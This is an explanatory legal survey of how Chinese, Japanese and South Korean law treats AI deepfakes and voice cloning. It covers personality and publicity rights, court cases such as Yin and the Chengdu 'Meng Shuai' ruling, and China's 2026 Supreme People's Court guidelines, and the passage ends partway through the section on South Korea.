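# Likeness rights, insult laws and deepfake statutes against AI impersonation in Asia

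## The legal tools and what each one protects

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording, made with artificial intelligence (AI), in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did or said. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, a term for any images, audio and video that AI makes or alters. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) traces the word to a Reddit user of that name who in 2017 put celebrities' faces on the actors in pornographic films.

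Asian countries use very different laws against AI impersonation. China gives people a right in their own likeness, meaning the features by which others recognise them, including their voice. Indian judges order platforms and unnamed uploaders to take copies down. South Korea prosecutes people who make sexual deepfakes, Singaporean officials can order removals and corrections, and Thai prosecutors can use a law against insulting the monarchy that long predates the technology. Whether a victim has any remedy depends on which interest the local law protects.

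### Raw material and cost

AI can imitate a face from a few photographs and a voice from a few seconds of speech. Current voice-cloning systems work from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), and the tests in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) showed almost no gain in similarity once the clip passed four seconds. Anyone who has given an interview or posted a birthday video has made that much speech available. Public figures can hardly withhold such material. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026), which presents a method for swapping faces in video, used reference pictures found through Google Images for some of its demonstrations.

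Voice cloning has become easy because developers do the hardest part, training the model, once, before anyone picks a victim. They train it on a great many voices, and it can then imitate a new one from a short sample, which engineers call zero-shot cloning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their small *X-Voice* model on 420,000 hours of speech and released it openly. It can imitate a person's voice in 30 languages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that real-time voice cloning runs on consumer hardware, and Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, counts 1,018 tools for AI voice generation and cloning by 2024. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

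### Claims that a victim can bring

Personality rights are legal rights in one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy that people hold because they are persons. Article 990 of the National People's Congress's *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lists likeness alongside life and health. Peng and Lee (2025), whose *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* compares China, Singapore and the United States, explain that a Chinese claimant need not show falsehood, malice or commercial gain. However, the relevant public must be able to tell whose face or voice it is, which lawyers call the recognisability test. German law on images uses a similar test. Its consent rule covers an AI-generated picture if a viewer would recognise the real person in it, according to *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a survey by the law firm DLA Piper.

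A publicity right is narrower and lets a person control, and charge for, the commercial use of their identity. Most American states have it in some form. Peng and Lee give the example of White v. Samsung, in which a federal appeals court upheld the television presenter Vanna White's claim over a commercial whose robot merely resembled her. Some states do not protect the voice, and some require proof that the claimant's identity already had market value, which excludes most private people. Where the right covers only advertising and merchandise, it does not protect against pornography.

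When Peng and Lee wrote in 2025, Singapore recognised neither a publicity right nor a general right to privacy. A performer there might have to sue for passing off, a claim that English judges developed to stop one trader from selling goods as another's. The claimant must prove goodwill (a reputation that brings in customers), a misrepresentation to the public, and damage, so the claim is little use to anyone who is not well known. In the UK, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the government's March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, well-known artists may be able to rely on passing off or trade marks, but lesser-known artists and the general public will find them insufficient.

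Defamation protects reputation. In Singapore the claimant must show that a statement refers to them, is defamatory and reached a third party. American claimants must also prove that the statement is false, and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Defamation is an awkward fit for deepfakes because a claim needs an audience that takes the material as fact. Peng and Lee point to Doe v. Friendfinder Network, in which an American court dismissed a defamation claim over a fabricated dating profile for that reason, and they expect that a disclaimer or satirical framing could defeat a claim over a deepfake too. Many Asian countries also treat defamation as a crime, so the speaker risks prison. In Japan and South Korea even a true statement can be an offence.

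Lawsuits take months or years and a clip spreads in hours, so claimants often start by asking for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a judge makes before trial. In urgent cases the judge may make it *ex parte*, without hearing the other side. A John Doe order binds people whose names the claimant does not yet know; Indian courts often call the unknown defendant "Ashok Kumar". For either order, the claimant still needs an underlying claim, such as a personality right or passing off.

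### Powers of the state and duties on companies

A royal-insult law, also called a lèse-majesté law, protects the standing of the crown by making it a crime to insult a monarch or royal family. Thailand's Section 112 is the best-known example in Asia.

Legislators wrote deepfake offences with synthetic media in mind, and most cover one kind of harm. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a survey of laws on harmful online information, describes South Korea's 2024 amendments on sexual deepfakes and a Singaporean election law that bans realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising. Italy created a broader offence in September 2025. According to DLA Piper, it carries one to five years in prison for spreading AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or audio without consent, where the material could deceive people about its authenticity and causes unjust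 harm.

Platform duties fall on companies, including intermediaries, which are services that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks, search engines and domain registrars. A labelling duty requires a company to mark synthetic media as synthetic; China requires both visible labels and machine-readable markers. A takedown duty requires a company to remove material after a complaint or an official order. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a verified notice to remove non-consensual intimate images, and covers no other kind of impersonation.

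Takedown duties often work through a safe harbour, which protects an intermediary from liability for users' content as long as the intermediary meets set conditions. In British copyright practice, for example, a host that receives a request to remove an infringing copy either removes it or becomes liable for it. The United States is the outlier because Section 230 of its Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over users' posts, whether or not they respond to complaints.

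National versions of every tool differ, so the table gives the usual form of each.

| Tool | Who may act | What they must prove | Does falsity or commercial use matter? | Target | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality right | The person copied; in some countries, close relatives after death | Use of a recognisable likeness or voice without consent, and resulting harm | Neither | Maker or user of the copy | Injunction, damages, public apology |
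| Publicity right | The person copied; in some places, their estate | Unauthorised commercial use of identity; sometimes prior market value | Commercial use does | Advertiser or seller | Injunction, damages |
| Passing off | A trader or performer with goodwill | Goodwill, misrepresentation, damage | Both | Business behind the goods | Injunction, damages or profits |
| Civil defamation | The person whose reputation suffers | A defamatory statement about them that reached a third party | Falsity does; truth is usually a defence | Maker or publisher | Damages, injunction |
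| Criminal defamation | Police and prosecutors, often after a complaint | Damage to reputation, and intent | Falsity in some countries only | Maker or sharer | Fine or prison |
| Royal-insult law | Police and prosecutors | Insult to a royal whom the law covers | Neither | Maker or sharer | Prison |
| Deepfake crimes | Police and prosecutors | The listed harm, such as a sexual or electoral fake | Realism usually does; commercial use rarely | Maker or sharer | Fine or prison |
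| Platform duties | Regulator; sometimes the victim, by notice | Material of a listed type, and failure to label or remove it | Depends on the listed type | Platform or AI provider | Label, removal, penalty |

### A singer's cloned voice

Suppose somebody clones a popular singer's voice from a radio interview. An advertisement on a social network then shows her seeming to say that an investment app, which she has never heard of, doubled her savings. The case is invented but typical. Bosher mentions a fake investment advertisement featuring Martin Lewis, a British broadcaster on personal finance, and Peng and Lee mention a fake advertisement in which Taylor Swift appeared to endorse a cookware giveaway.

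The singer has a strong claim in China because listeners recognise her voice and she did not consent to its use. DLA Piper reports that Chinese courts have found infringement where sellers used synthesised celebrity voices to promote products. She does not have to show that the app is a fraud. She would do about as well in an American state whose publicity right covers the voice, since an endorsement is clearly a commercial use, but she could lose in a state that protects only name and picture because her voice would not be covered.

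A woman whose cloned voice is used to promote an app probably also has a claim in passing off, provided she is famous enough. The misrepresentation is that she recommends the app, and the damage is to her trade in endorsements. A wedding singer with no endorsement income would struggle to prove the right kind of goodwill, even if her clients recognised the voice and lost money because they trusted her, but a personality right would still cover her.

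A defamation claim is harder because recommending an app does not disgrace anybody. The singer would have to argue that listeners think less of her, perhaps because they believe she took money to lead her fans into a scam. In England, the House of Lords accepted a similar argument in Tolley v Fry (1931), when it let an amateur golfer sue over a chocolate advertisement that implied he had traded on his amateur status for money. If the app were honest but mediocre, she would probably have no defamation case.

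When a scammer uses an AI clip impersonating a singer to take listeners' savings, royal-insult laws don't protect her because she is not royal. Most criminal deepfake laws don't cover the clip either, because it is neither sexual nor about an election, although an Italian prosecutor could charge whoever spread it. Ordinary fraud law covers the listeners who lost their savings, but Peng and Lee observe that courts tend to treat fraud as an economic injury, which leaves out what happened to the singer.

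Whether platform duties help her depends heavily on where she is. Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets officials order the removal of impersonations and scams, but it gives her no claim for damages. European Union rules that apply from August 2026 require professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes, but a swindler will ignore them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act does not cover the clip, and Section 230 shields the network from liability. Nobody knows who made the advertisement, which weakens every claim against its maker. Her best first step is probably an *ex parte* John Doe injunction that names the network as a party, in a country whose courts grant them.

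### Authority over an image that has no price

The singer's case is easy for most legal systems because her voice is worth money. The philosophical question is whether people have authority over their image when no money is at stake. Kirkpatrick argues that they do, even when nobody is harmed.

Kirkpatrick starts with a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman. B uses A's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake, with technology that guarantees that neither A nor anyone else will ever learn of it, so A's reputation, career and peace of mind are safe. Kirkpatrick thinks that B still wrongs A, and he finds the usual explanations inadequate. Öhman argues that such pornography belongs to a system that oppresses women, but Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, white, heterosexual man would be a victim too. The philosophers Story and Jenkins locate the wrong in tampering with someone's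 social identity, but that requires an audience.

Kirkpatrick compares the deepfake to a forged cheque. A owes B £50. Before A can pay, B steals A's chequebook, forges the signature and pays himself £50. B has received only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because only A had the standing to authorise the payment. Kirkpatrick argues that a person who makes a deepfake similarly forges a performance. Consent cures this wrong, but a label does not, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. On this view, a publicity right protects too little, because it is usually justified on economic grounds.

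The argument may seem to condemn things people ordinarily do without permission, such as showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, painting celebrities and drawing cruel cartoons of politicians. Kirkpatrick answers that these are depictions, shaped by the artist's own skill and perception, whereas a deepfake is a simulation that uses the person's biometric features as raw material.

The distinction is useful, but it does not settle what the law should be. Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions about the hidden deepfake are deadlocked, and Story and Jenkins doubt that a maker who keeps it private does anything inherently wrong. The line between depiction and simulation also depends on how the copy was made, whereas audiences respond to the result. In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), which Kirkpatrick cites for the right to refuse an endorsement, the snack company had hired a human impersonator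 to sound like the singer Tom Waits. Waits won, although the imitation involved no algorithm. A statute that followed Kirkpatrick's principle strictly would cover an AI satire that everybody recognises as a joke, but would cover the human impersonator only if read broadly.

Existing laws differ on whether a fake must be shared to be unlawful. Germany's consent rule for images covers distribution and public display, so it doesn't apply to a file that stays on its maker's computer. In Spain, according to DLA Piper, manipulating someone's image without permission can be unlawful even if the result is never published. Legislators must also decide whether people may sell the rights to their likeness. Peng and Lee cite the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman's warning that broad publicity rights may leave people with less control over their identity if legislators treat it too much like property. Bosher's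 proposal for Britain addresses that concern by making the right impossible to waive, and the right would last until 70 years after death.

Legislators have relied more on punishment than on consent. Abbas and colleagues estimate that about 45% of the world's binding laws on harmful online information punish people who create or knowingly spread it, about 35% impose duties on platforms, and about 6% centre on victims' rights and remedies. The categories overlap, and the count excludes general defamation law, so it provides little evidence about the older tools.

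There are four competing views on what the law should do next. One is that a recognisable copy of a person should be unlawful unless that person agreed to it or an exception applies. Another is that platforms and AI providers should have duties, because they can act when the maker is anonymous or abroad. A third is that the state should punish the maker for a deepfake offence, defamation or insulting the crown. Defenders of satire and reporting argue that only specified harms, such as fraud, sexual fakes and election deception, should be unlawful.

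## The case for a right in one's own face and voice: China's courts

The case for a consent rule is that people normally decide what their own face and voice are used to say, and an impersonator who makes a copy talk takes that decision away. The decision matters because others rely on a face and a voice to work out who is speaking and whether to trust them. On this view, the wrong is the same whether or not the words were false, the victim lost money, or anyone had heard of her.

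China's courts come close to this view, and the rule can help people who aren't famous. Two members of a photography group on the messaging service WeChat, whom the court calls Cheng and Sun, fell out over pictures that Sun had made. He used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photo into a scantily clad anime figure and posted the image to the group. She repeatedly asked him to stop, but he made more, including one of a figure with three arms, and sent them to her privately. The Beijing Internet Court ordered Sun to apologise publicly and pay for her emotional distress. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates the court's summary of the case, one of eight it released in September 2025.

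Cheng would have struggled under most of the older claims. A claim based on falsity would have been weak because nobody mistakes an anime drawing for a photograph, and she had no endorsement income to lose. Her likeness claim succeeded because group members could recognize her from the figure's face, its pose and the conversation around it. The court also found that the picture harmed her reputation by setting off vulgar remarks, so the case does not test consent alone. But the court held that sending pictures to Cheng privately also violated her dignity, although nobody else saw them.

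The rule is also practical, because a victim can usually show that a copy is recognisable and that she never agreed to it, whereas only the maker knows the maker's intentions and earnings. But such a broad rule may catch accidental resemblance, or uses that people ought to be free to make. How serious this problem is depends on how the law defines a likeness, what exceptions it allows, and whose recognition counts.

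### The Civil Code's rules

Article 1018 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, defines a likeness as the external image of a particular person, in a recording, sculpture, drawing or other medium, by which others can identify that person. The definition does not mention the face. The article allows each person to make, use and publish their own likeness, or license others to do so.

Under Article 1019 of the Civil Code, in the World Intellectual Property Organization's English text, nobody may infringe a person's likeness by vilifying it or by forging it with information technology. This clause covers deepfakes most directly. The article also bars making, using or publishing a likeness without consent unless the law provides otherwise. Even someone who owns the copyright in a portrait needs the sitter's consent to publish it. The General Principles of Civil Law, which the Code replaced,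 had barred only the use of a person's likeness for profit, and legislators dropped that condition.

The Code covers voices more briefly. Article 1023 applies the rules on likeness to a person's voice, with any necessary changes. Chinese judges therefore tend to speak of "voice rights and interests" rather than a separate voice right, and have had to work out for themselves what it means to recognise someone by sound.

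Article 1020 lists five exceptions, and each covers only reasonable use:

- using images that are already public for personal study, art appreciation, teaching or research, as far as necessary
- unavoidable use in news reporting
- use by state bodies, as far as their legal duties require
- unavoidable use in showing a particular public place
- use that protects the public interest or the interests of the person shown

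Article 999 also allows reasonable use of names and likenesses in reporting and public criticism that serve the public interest. Neither article has a specific exception for satire, so a satirist has to argue that the joke is criticism in the public interest.

Under Article 995 a victim can demand that the infringer stop, repair the damage to her reputation and apologise. These claims never expire, so someone who discovers an old fake can still have it removed. If an infringer refuses to apologise, Article 1000 lets the court publish an announcement or the judgment itself and charge the infringer for it. Compensation for financial loss can be based on what the victim lost or what the infringer gained. Damages for distress require serious harm.

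### Yin v. Company A and others

The Beijing Internet Court first applied these rules to a cloned voice on 23 April 2024. The claimant, a voice actor named Yin, had noticed videos all over several popular apps that used Yin's voice to read scripts Yin had never seen. Yin compared the audio and traced it to a text-to-speech product, software that reads out whatever a user types.

The voice had reached the public through several ordinary business deals. A media company had commissioned a sound recording from Yin and owned the copyright in it. It gave the audio to a software company under a data agreement that allowed AI use. The software company built the text-to-speech product from that single recording and sold it on another firm's cloud platform. A reseller ordered the product for an app operator, which added it unaltered to its own service. Users of the app then made the videos that Yin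 had heard.

The media company and the software company argued that they had permission. The court disagreed, because copyright in a recording does not cover the speaker's identity. The media company could copy and sell Yin's performance, but it could not license somebody else to generate new speech in Yin's voice. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property law firm, concludes that a business now needs permission to use the recording and separate, explicit permission to use the voice with AI. Article 1019 already separates a portrait's copyright from the sitter's consent, and the court treated voice recordings the same way.

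The court also had to decide whether the synthetic voice was legally Yin's. It held that a synthetic voice is recognisable if its timbre, intonation and pronunciation lead the general public, or the public in a relevant field, to associate it with a particular person. The judges compared the voices and found them highly consistent. Recognition was the easier part of the case, since nobody disputed that the product came only from Yin's recording.

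Yin sought compensation from all the defendants but an apology only from the software company and the app operator. The court divided responsibility as follows.

| Defendant | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recording and licensed it for AI use | Pays damages jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Built the text-to-speech voice | Apologises and pays damages |
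| Cloud platform | Sold the product | No liability |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the app operator | No liability |
| App operator | Offered the voice to its users | Apologises, pays nothing |

Marks & Clerk report that the media company also had to apologise, but the summaries from the court and WIPO do not mention an apology. The court awarded Yin 250,000 yuan (about US$35,000) in damages. According to WIPO, Yin had claimed 600,000 yuan. In setting the amount, the court considered the circumstances of the infringement, the price of similar products and the videos' play counts.

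The app operator had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to think the voice was licensed, so it was not at fault and owed no damages. It still had to apologise, because it had used Yin's voice without Yin's consent. It seems sensible to treat any use without consent as wrongful but to award damages only against those at fault, although this leaves a victim with little if the companies at fault are insolvent or abroad.

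A later case extended liability to a business that profited from a voice clone. Li, an educator known for advice on raising children, found an online shop using videos of Li's lectures and a synthetic version of Li's voice to sell books on family education. A live-streamer had published the video, and the bookseller argued that it had not made the video itself. The court held the bookseller jointly liable because it had commissioned the promotion, could have checked the video and stood to gain from the sales. It was enough that a certain range of listeners could match the voice to Li. However, Li's face was on the screen, which made the voice easier to identify than it would have been in an audio clip.

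### A swapped face and an artificial companion

The Beijing Internet Court applied the recognisability test to a less exact copy in 2026. The actress Dilraba Dilmurat had found a character with her face in a short drama, a serial with very brief episodes watched mostly on phones. She sued the production company and the company that streamed the drama. According to *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026), the production company argued that the resemblance was a coincidence, since it had never typed a prompt about her and some resemblance was statistically probable. It also said it had removed the material as soon as she complained.

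The court found swapped faces in two segments of the 44-episode series. It held that a generated face can infringe even if it differs slightly from the real one, as long as the public recognises the person. The actress could point to comments in which viewers had named her. The production company argued that the resemblance was a coincidence, but technical problems stopped it from demonstrating how it had made the character, and the judge treated the defence as unproven. The streaming company had bought the distribution rights properly, but the court held it liable too because it had not reviewed the content. Both companies had to apologise on their video platforms and compensate the actress.

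According to an article on the legal directory Chambers (2026), which names the parties, a claimant needs to be recognisable only within an industry or a community of fans, not to the general public. This test suits celebrities, because the training data of a model built on internet pictures probably includes many photographs of a star. The model could therefore reproduce her features without anyone asking for her, and a company's honest denial that it used her name would prove little.

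The court has also protected a person against an AI character whose appearance and lines were not fixed. An accounting app let users create "AI companions", choose their names and pictures, and make them a partner, sibling or parent. Many users based their companion on a well-known public figure, whom the court calls He. The app's algorithms recommended the character to other users, and its "training" feature collected pictures and phrases from users so that the character could send flirtatious messages.

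The company said it only provided technology. The court disagreed and held it liable as a content provider, because it had designed the rules and algorithms that encouraged users to build the character and had made the results part of its service. The court found that the character infringed He's name and likeness, and that it also violated He's dignity and freedom because strangers could conduct a simulated relationship with He without He's consent. A defamation claim would not have covered most of this harm, which did not consist of a false statement.

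The right has limits, as the case of a video blogger called Liao shows. A company turned Liao's videos of ancient Chinese costume into templates that let paying users insert their own faces. The templates kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, clothing, movements and lighting. The court held that the company had not infringed Liao's likeness rights, because these features can be separated from the person and a viewer would recognise someone else. But the company had processed Liao's facial data to make the templates, so it had to apologise and pay for emotional distress under the rules on personal information.

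The Beijing court chose these cases for publication, so they show its reasoning but not how often claimants win. They are not binding precedents. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has designated only Yin's and He's cases from that collection as "typical", which gives them more weight with other judges.

### The voice called Meng Shuai

A court in Chengdu reached the opposite result in December 2024. The claimant was a professional voice actor who worked steadily in advertising, audiobooks and corporate videos but was not a celebrity. An app sold a synthetic voice called "Meng Shuai" that he believed copied his. The app's owner said it had trained its model on open-source or properly licensed data and had not cloned any individual. Marks & Clerk describe the ruling and the criticism that followed when it became public.

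Both sides brought voiceprint reports, which measure the acoustic similarity of two voices. The actor's four reports put the similarity between 88.32% and 95.35%, and the company's two put it at 65.36% and 63.46%. The judges declined to rely on any of them. They listened to the voices in court and accepted that they were similar, but decided that neither was distinctive enough for the general public to connect the product with the actor. They said that without proof of infringement, he had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits". He lost on every claim, and neither side appealed.

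Part of the reasoning is defensible. Many people sound alike, and if every resemblance were unlawful, the first actor to sue could prevent others with similar voices from working. A right against taking someone's identity therefore has to allow accidental resemblance. The judges also had reason to distrust acoustic similarity scores that differed by more than 20 percentage points, and such scores do not show whether human listeners would recognise anyone.

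However, voiceprints were relevant to whether the company had copied his voice. The court never resolved that question because it did not make the company disclose its training data. Marks & Clerk point out that a national technical standard already expected AI providers to check their training data for infringement risks, so asking for records would have been reasonable. In the Dilraba case, the company could not demonstrate its process and lost the argument that the resemblance was a coincidence. In Chengdu, by contrast, the actor was disadvantaged by not knowing what was in someone else's model. The company's victory would have been much easier to accept if it had shown clean records.

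The choice of audience may matter even more. The Beijing test requires only that people in the relevant field recognise the voice, and for an actor those people include the advertisers and producers who hire them. The Chengdu court asked whether the general public would recognise it. Millions of people may know the sound of an audiobook narrator without knowing whose voice it is, so the Chengdu test gives the narrator almost no protection. The narrator's clients can recognise the voice, and they are also the people most likely to buy the cheaper synthetic version. Critics in China warned that under such a test companies could take most voice actors' work for free.

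Fame is therefore not a formal requirement in China, but it is very useful evidence. Legal advice published by Chambers recommends that celebrities gather press references, social media records and market surveys in advance because reputation is "critical to the enforcement of personality rights". A private person has a stronger case when the copy circulates among people who know her, as Cheng's did. The promise that a victim need not be famous is least reliable for an unknown actor whose voice circulates among strangers.

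In June 2025, six months after the Chengdu ruling, the Supreme People's Court selected Yin's case as a typical case. This strongly suggests that the court prefers the approach taken there, but the selection did not overturn the Chengdu judgment.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidelines of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued 24 articles on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. The text is in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that judges across the country will be expected to follow the document when they apply the Civil Code to AI, although it is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation and creates no new law.

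Article 4 lets a person sue anyone who uses AI without consent to process their name or likeness, generates a recognisable digital replica and then uses or publishes it. The same applies to anyone who uses a person's voice as training material to generate a recognisable imitation. Making the replica behave badly or make false statements in a way that lowers the person's standing also infringes their right to reputation. The article also protects the dead, through their close relatives.

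A lawyer quoted in *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) summed up the standard as "identifiable equals infringement", which slightly overstates it. Article 4 allows for other laws that permit a use, so the Civil Code's exceptions still apply, and Article 3 normally requires a claimant to show that the defendant was at fault. Judges assessing fault should consider, among other things, how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions its provider took, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

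Article 4's wording also leaves some gaps. It concerns a replica that somebody has used or published, whereas Article 1019 of the Code forbids making one at all, so only the Code covers a deepfake that stays on its maker's computer. The voice rule applies to speech taken "as training material", but zero-shot cloning tools are already trained when they receive a sample of the victim's voice. A judge would probably treat the sample as covered, since the victim's loss is the same and Article 1023 of the Code has no such condition, but a defendant could contest this.

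Under Article 7, a user who deliberately prompts an AI system into producing infringing content is liable for the harm. The system's provider becomes liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time, for example by stopping the output or blocking the prompts that produce it. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. A similar rule covers content that infringes someone's rights without any malicious prompt, such as a chatbot's invented accusation. The *People's Court Daily* article *以人为本智能向善* (2026) compares this to the Civil Code's existing safe harbour for internet platforms.

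The safe harbour is a compromise. According to Zhao, the court made fault the general rule so that heavy liability would not discourage early-stage innovation. Yet 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that members of the court's adjudication committee wanted judges to restrain AI companies' pursuit of profit. Companies cannot always wait for a complaint before acting. The operator of the companion app was liable because it had organised the infringing content itself, and the streaming company in the Dilraba case was liable because it had not reviewed a series that it chose to distribute.

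Article 8 of the guidelines explains how to apply urgent orders to AI. Article 997 of the Civil Code already allowed a person to ask a court to stop an infringement of personality rights before it caused irreparable harm. In *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, the *China Youth Daily* reporter 刘 (2026) describes an example that the court official Si Yanli gave at the press conference, in which somebody swaps a person's face into fabricated sexual material. If the victim has evidence and waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair, the judge can order the user to stop, and can order the platform and the AI provider to take measures that prevent the material from spreading. According to the *People's Court Daily*, the article responds to victims' difficulty in proving their case, the lack of places to complain and the cost of suing. An urgent order helps most with delay, but the victim still has to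 find evidence, and somebody within the court's reach has to carry out the order.

Buyers can also claim punitive damages if a fake celebrity endorsement amounts to fraud, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. In the invented case of the singer and the investment app, the singer would sue over her voice and the customers could sue over the deception.

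Under the guidelines, an unauthorised, recognisable clone of a voice can infringe its owner's rights, a person who prompts a system to make infringing content cannot blame the system, and an AI provider cannot ignore a valid notice. Developers may generally train models on lawfully public personal information within reasonable limits, unless the person has objected or the use would significantly affect them. The court left open whether AI output can have copyright and whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, because the people it consulted disagreed too much.

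Article 4 does not define whose recognition counts, so a judge could still apply either the Beijing or the Chengdu test. Training data also remains central to a voice claim under the article, and the actor in Chengdu could not prove what that data contained. In copyright disputes, a developer who denies infringement must now produce evidence about its training data, because nobody else has access to it. Voice actors lack that access too, but officials described the rule only for copyright. An actor would have to persuade a judge to extend the reasoning to voice claims, or to demand the records under the guidelines' general provisions on evidence.

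Short dramas will test what counts as a recognisable face. Chen reports that producers use "face-blending" to borrow a star's looks without exactly copying any one face, and that a low-quality AI drama can cost only a few hundred yuan. If fans still recognise the actress, the Dilraba ruling should cover the blend. If half recognise her and half recognise someone else, there may be two claimants or none, and the guidelines contain no rule for deciding which.

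## Other forms of the right: Japan, South Korea and Denmark

China's Civil Code treats a face or a voice as part of the person, so anyone can sue over a copy of their own. Other countries have used different areas of law. Japanese judges developed two rights, one for everybody and one for people whose image sells things. South Korea's legislature protected celebrities through a statute on unfair competition between businesses, and Denmark's government wants to add a right for everyone to the Copyright Act. The legal basis affects who can sue, which uses they can stop, and whether anyone can act after the person has died.

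### Japan's Pink Lady test

No Japanese statute contains a publicity right, but the Supreme Court recognised the right in February 2012, in a case that the pop duo Pink Lady brought against a weekly magazine. The magazine had illustrated an article about dieting with an old picture of the singers, without their permission (Mendis, Ducato and Ueno, *Deepfake Technology and the Law*, 2025).

The court ruled against Pink Lady. It held that a name or likeness symbolises its owner's personality, so others may not use it without good reason. Some people's likenesses also attract customers, and the court called the exclusive right to exploit that drawing power a publicity right. But famous people have to tolerate appearing in news, commentary and creative works, so a use infringes the publicity right only if its sole aim is to exploit the drawing power. The court gave three examples: selling the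 likeness as something to look at, such as a poster; putting it on goods to make them stand out, such as a T-shirt; and using it in advertising.

Japan's government has been working out what this means for AI. In March 2025 the law firm Baker McKenzie finished a study for the economy ministry, *不正競争防止法におけるパブリシティ価値の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2025), on protecting the value of celebrities' identities through unfair competition law. A Ministry of Justice panel of scholars and practising lawyers then met five times between April and July 2026. The ministry released the panel's report on 7 August and wants lawyers, rights holders and businesses to use it as a guideline, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*. At the time, no Japanese court had ruled on a right in one's voice. The report interprets existing law, so judges can disagree with it, and the government is still considering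 whether to legislate.

### Cloned voices in Japan

The panel agreed that the publicity right covers voices. Its draft report of July 2026 explains that a voice, like a name or face, distinguishes one person from another and symbolises personality. The Ministry of Justice's summary of the final report, *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会 取りまとめ報告書* (2026), discusses hypothetical cases. If somebody clones a singer's voice, has it perform another artist's song and earns advertising money from the upload, the voice itself is the product. A cloned endorsement, as in the hypothetical case of the singer and the investment app, counts as advertising.

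A person can have drawing power without being nationally famous. In 2017 the Osaka High Court held that an instructor of a foreign fitness programme called Ritmix, with a following among Japanese enthusiasts, had it. In 2023 the Tokyo District Court held that a game producer who was well known among players did not, but several panel members thought he could have qualified. The panel also saw commercial use as evidence of drawing power, since people rarely pay to copy an identity that attracts nobody. A wedding singer with a loyal local clientele might therefore have a claim.

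Proving whose voice it is may be harder. AI output is rarely identical to the original, and the panel accepted that voices identify people less reliably than names or faces do. It advised judges to consider everything that accompanies the sound, such as a video title that names the singer or a voice actor's anime character. This helps against uploaders careless enough to leave such clues, but a company can remove them by selling a narrator's voice under an invented name, as the app in Chengdu allegedly did. The narrator's publicity claim would then probably fail, because customers who cannot tell whose voice it is are not buying it for the narrator's reputation.

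The narrator could instead rely on the general right against unjustified use, which does not depend on drawing power. The panel considered someone who clones a singer's voice for fun and posts the result without earning anything. Normally this doesn't infringe the publicity right, although it might if the uploader built a large audience to the singer's detriment. But the singer also has an interest in controlling her voice and in not seeming to have given performances she never gave. Judges would ask whether the use goes beyond what a person must tolerate in social life, considering her position and the purpose, manner and necessity of the use. The panel concluded only that such a clip may infringe the right, so a victim has little certainty before she sues.

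It was much firmer about sexual fakes. Publishing one is very likely to infringe the general right whether or not the maker profits, and a private person's claim is about as strong as an actor's. The victim usually needs only to recognise herself, whereas China's recognisability test requires that other people recognise her.

A publicity claim usually recovers roughly the licence fee the celebrity could have charged, and a general claim compensates for distress. Victims can seek injunctions under either right, and can also ask a social network to delete the post. Masaru Terui, a lawyer who represents the billionaire Yusaku Maezawa in a suit against Meta over scam advertisements, told Mendis and colleagues' roundtables that awards are usually no more than 3 million yen (about £14,000). He said such small awards discourage victims from going to court.

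The panel also thought that a company infringes the publicity right if it charges for an AI system and advertises how easily the system can imitate real celebrities. Members could not agree whether training a model to imitate a particular actor infringes the right before anyone sells the result, but they thought an actor could sometimes obtain an order against such training to prevent a later infringement.

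Japan's competition statute offers another route, but it protects signs that identify a business to customers. Viewers usually understand that an actor in a shampoo advertisement is recommending the shampoo, not making it. The rules against copying a well-known business sign would therefore not cover most fake endorsements, although rules on misleading customers might apply. Where a performer's likeness does serve as a business sign, a talent agency can sue in its own name.

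### South Korea's rule for well-known people

South Korea's legislature addressed the endorsement problem through competition law. A 2021 amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act forbids businesses from using another person's name, portrait, voice or signature for their own trade without permission, in a way that breaches fair commercial practice. The ban applies only if the identity is widely recognised in Korea and has economic value, and the use harms the person's economic interests.

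These conditions exclude many victims. An audiobook narrator whom nobody can name isn't widely recognised, and neither is a teenager whose classmates clone her voice. A foreign star without a Korean following may not qualify either. Someone who makes a deepfake out of spite or to spread a political rumour is not using it for a business. The separate crimes for sexual and election deepfakes cover some of these cases.

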